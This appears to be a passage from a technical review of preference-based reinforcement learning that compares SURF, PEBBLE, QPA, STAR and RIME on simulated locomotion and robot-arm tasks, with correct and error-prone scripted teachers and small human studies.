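| RLP | Retrains on the policy's new responses | Both | Shared or common content is good | Common mistakes |
| DIAL | Matches old and new embeddings | Both | Good responses look alike in both sets | Hidden changes in quality |
| OCRM | Trains the policy on them and reweights old labels | Policy | Old labels cover new behaviour | Very unequal weights, missing examples |

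Most of the evidence for each method comes from its inventors, who know how to tune it. Other researchers are less likely to favour the method, but they often rerun it to compare it with their own, so they have little reason to tune it well. For example, RLP did worse than plain PPO in three of four settings when Ackermann and colleagues reran it as a baseline for OCRM.

Outside researchers have tested SURF more than the other methods. None of the four outside comparisons below includes REED as a baseline, so the evidence for it still comes from the experiments of Metcalf and colleagues.

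### SURF against PEBBLE with correct answers

Hu and colleagues ran SURF's official code as a baseline for QPA. They ran each method five times, with a scripted teacher that answered every query correctly. The table gives final returns for locomotion and success rates for the robot arm, with standard deviations.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 |
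| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 ± 144 | 379 ± 256 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 |
| Cheetah, running | 140 | 499 ± 204 | 591 ± 62 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 342 ± 103 |
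| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 |

SURF scored higher than PEBBLE in nine of the 15 settings. In five of those, its lead was larger than either method's standard deviation: all four walker settings and the running quadruped with 600 queries. PEBBLE never led by that much. On the cheetah, the higher-scoring method changed twice as the number of queries rose, which suggests the differences there are mostly noise.

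PEBBLE did better on all three robot-arm tasks, whereas SURF had won on all six in its own paper. Each method had five runs, with standard deviations near 40 points, so even the 30-point gap on opening a door is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 26. The results therefore don't show whether pseudo-labels help or hurt on these tasks. In the earlier results of Metcalf and colleagues, SURF beat PEBBLE in seven of eight settings.

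QPA, which uses no pseudo-labels, scored higher than SURF in all 15 settings. The gap was larger than each method's standard deviation in only two settings, the walking walker and the cheetah with 100 queries each. Hu and colleagues enlarged QPA's query buffer from ten trajectories to 30 or 60 for the robot-arm tasks but kept SURF at its published settings. When they added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time, cropping the labelled segments usually helped. Cropping needs no unqueried trajectories.

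### The opposite result in STAR

In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues compared SURF and PEBBLE on three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, again with five runs and correct answers. They used 100 queries each for the cheetah, pressing a button and opening a window, 200 for the walker, 1,000 for the quadruped, and 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. The scores below are fractions of the performance of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward.

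| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Robot arm | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Hu and colleagues had tested the same three locomotion tasks with almost the same numbers of queries (150 instead of 200 for the walker). Their results, converted to the same scale, average 0.59 for PEBBLE and 0.65 for SURF. The ranking therefore depends on who runs the experiment, even when the queries are answered correctly.

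One possible reason is that Bai and colleagues gave all methods the same settings. SURF's published commands seem to train the reward model for much longer than PEBBLE's on the walker. If the shared settings removed that difference, SURF lost an advantage that did not come from unqueried data. The averages also have no measure of spread, and STAR's perfect robot-arm score is hard to reconcile with the success rates of 65% and 81% that the same paper reports for two of the three tasks.

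STAR treats confidence in the opposite way to SURF. It replaces a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$, so the loss on a pair is lowest when the preferred segment's total reward leads by

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the loss is lowest at a lead of 4.6 points, and any larger lead increases it. At its usual threshold of 0.99, SURF gives a pair a pseudo-label only once the lead reaches the same 4.6 points, and training on that label then pushes the lead higher. Bai and colleagues found that tasks with few labels, where SURF should help most, did best with a larger $\varepsilon$ and so with less confident reward models.

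STAR still reuses unjudged transitions, but only to train the policy. It trains a conservative value function using only actions in the replay buffer, and keeps the policy close to the actions to which that function assigns high values. Removing this part lowered the cheetah's return from 714 to 580, removing the softened labels lowered it to 609, and removing both lowered it to 492. On the cheetah, SURF overestimated the value of its policy by 32% and STAR by 7%. Bai and colleagues give no such figure for PEBBLE, so SURF's larger overestimate may not come from the pseudo-labels.

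### Teachers that make mistakes

All these comparisons used a program that never gave a wrong answer. *B-Pref* also provides scripted teachers with human-like faults. Let $\delta$ be 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a segment. If the policy earns 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, it earns 20 on average in a 50-step segment, so $\delta$ is 2.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
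| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals differ by less than $\delta$ |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both segments earn less than $\delta$ |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight than earlier ones |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ |

*B-Pref* used its teachers to compare PEBBLE with the on-policy method, which discards each trajectory after one update. Both methods had the exploration phase and chose queries by disagreement, which removed two differences that had confounded the original comparison. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, and much better on the robot arm. This supports reusing unjudged trajectories to train the policy, although the learning algorithms also differ in other ways. The test isn't independent, because PEBBLE's three inventors also worked on the benchmark.

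*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the Equal and Skip teachers did not hurt PEBBLE's performance. PEBBLE's average score was higher with them than with a perfect teacher on the walker, the quadruped and a hammering task, though often by less than the spread between runs. Labeling two equally good clips as a tie may produce better training data than forcing a choice between them.

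The Mistake teacher is much more damaging. Cheng and colleagues ran five algorithms with it, ten times at each of five error rates up to 30%, and gave the algorithms more answers when the error rate was higher. The table averages the results over the error rates.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500–1,000 | 692 ± 193 | 211 ± 195 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah | 500–1,000 | 605 ± 127 | 341 ± 178 | 602 ± 96 |
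| Quadruped | 2,000–4,000 | 209 ± 107 | 126 ± 40 | 416 ± 181 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000–20,000 | 50% ± 30 | 43% ± 28 | 86% ± 23 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 10,000–20,000 | 19% ± 30 | 16% ± 23 | 52% ± 43 |
| Hammering | 20,000–80,000 | 26% ± 32 | 11% ± 23 | 42% ± 42 |

In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, SURF scored lower than PEBBLE on every task, and on the walker and cheetah the gap was larger than either method's standard deviation. The walker had been SURF's best task, with a score of 830 from 150 correct answers in the runs by Hu and colleagues. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, SURF averaged 211 on the walker with at least 500 answers, some of them wrong, while PEBBLE scored higher than it had in the runs by Hu and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues did not report SURF's results with a perfect teacher, so differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the reversal.

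Wrong answers from the teacher also make SURF's confidence threshold an unreliable way to choose which pseudo-labels to trust. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, a reward model that predicts the teacher's answers accurately should never be more than 80% confident, even about an obvious pair, so no pair should pass a threshold of 0.99. Any pair that does pass has a prediction more confident than the answers justify. Its pseudo-label could still be right, because the teacher's mistakes don't change which clip is better. But a reward model that has memorised wrong answers will give wrong labels to pairs that nobody judged.

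### Using predictions to correct the answers

RIME also relies on its reward model's predictions, but it applies them to pairs that the teacher has judged. It drops answers to which the model assigns too low a probability. If that probability is below 0.001, RIME instead reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version, which is in effect a pseudo-label with the same confidence that SURF requires on the cheetah task.

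When 30% of the answers were wrong, reversing them raised the success rate on a button-pressing task from 51% to 80% and the walker's return from 693 to 741. Both gains are within about one standard deviation. Dropping suspicious answers had a larger effect. Without that step, the success rate was 35% and the return was 492.

RIME also trains the reward model on unqueried trajectories, by teaching it to predict the novelty reward during PEBBLE's exploration phase, so that the model has useful starting values when the first answers arrive. Without this step, the walker's return fell from 741 to 457 at a 30% error rate, and from 909 to 688 at 10%. Novelty doesn't measure what a person prefers, and training on later answers can overwrite what the model learned from it. The step also lets RIME keep the value function from the exploration phase, which PEBBLE resets, so a better reward model may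 not account for the whole gain. RIME's inventors reported these results themselves, from five runs.

Kang and colleagues had likewise found that pseudo-labels could not stabilise PEBBLE when the teacher made errors. Pseudo-labelling adds training pairs that no person has judged, with no answer to check the predicted label against, whereas RIME can compare its predictions with the teacher's answers.

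### Which answers are wrong

People probably don't make mistakes at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested mistakes that depend on what the clips show. Depending on the experiment, the teacher was more likely to err when two clips looked alike, when the robot's joints used very different forces, or when the reward model's prediction was uncertain.

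Li and colleagues compared PEBBLE, SURF, RIME and RUNE (which explores where reward models disagree) on the cheetah task, with 1,000 queries and five runs. SURF often performed worst across eight kinds of noise. The researchers suggest that its reward model amplifies the teacher's errors when it labels more pairs. This is plausible, but they did not test SURF without its pseudo-labels.

RIME was not reliably better than PEBBLE either. When the teacher got 40% of answers wrong, mostly on similar clips for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, RIME's return on the cheetah task was nearly zero, while PEBBLE's was 280 ± 206. RIME's filter detects answers that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions, so it has trouble finding mistakes on such clips.

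The kind of mistakes in the labels can matter more than how many there are. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. It chose wrongly in 46% of pairs, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was placed at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical pictures, where a wrong answer does little harm because the reward model has little difference to learn from.

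### What people have tested

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no robotics background to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student judged clips for RIME and PEBBLE at the same time, in shuffled order, without knowing which algorithm had produced them. Each algorithm received 100 answers in sessions of ten, which took about 20 minutes including waiting. The robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

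Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for backflips. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, since a student may prefer a different style of flip. RIME would have struggled with that many random errors. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a walker trained with RIME on 1,000 answers, 40% of them wrong at random, scored only 120. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that many of the students' disagreements were over flips of similar quality.

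Other tests with people were smaller or had no comparison. In QPA's test, two of the researchers answered 100 queries on one task. Bai and colleagues used 50 human queries for each of four skills, including making a cheetah prowl and a walker march. Their test showed that STAR could learn these skills, but not whether other methods could too.

None of these three studies tested SURF or REED. The closest evidence on pseudo-labels comes from LEASE, which raised average locomotion scores with 100 answers from crowd workers. But its dataset was fixed, so the policy could not add behaviour that the reward model overrated.

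### A better reward model can train a worse policy

Nearly all these comparisons measure how well the final policy performs, while the language-model studies of SSRM and ConsistRM mainly measure how accurate the reward model is. A method that does well on one measure may not do well on the other.

Suppose a test set has 90 pairs from the policy's old behaviour and 10 from its current behaviour. Reward model A gets 88 of the old pairs and 2 of the current ones right, an accuracy of 90%. Model B gets 65 and 9 right, an accuracy of 74%. B is more useful for the next policy update, because A is wrong about most of the current behaviour. SURF draws its unqueried pairs uniformly from the replay buffer and keeps those its reward model labels with high confidence, so its pseudo-labels could well improve accuracy more on old behaviour than on new.

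The two measures diverged in Hu and colleagues' navigation task. With the goal at (10, 10), a step straight towards it from (5, 5) leads to a true reward of −5.7 and a step sideways to one of −6.4, so a detour initially lowers the reward by only 0.7 points. The reward model trained on recent behaviour exaggerated this difference, yet the agent learned faster from that model.

More accurate labels don't guarantee a better policy. On a simulated football task, Li and colleagues found that a large vision-language model gave wrong answers 30% of the time and a smaller one 36%. But the agent trained on the larger model's labels reached a return of 85, and the one trained on the smaller model's labels reached 301. Each result comes from a single run and neither agent solved the task, so the difference could be chance.

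An experiment can show whether unqueried trajectories improved the reward model only if it holds the policy's training constant, as Metcalf and colleagues did for REED with frozen rewards. The same test on SURF, with and without wrong answers, would show whether its poor results come from a worse reward model or from how the reward model and policy change together during training.
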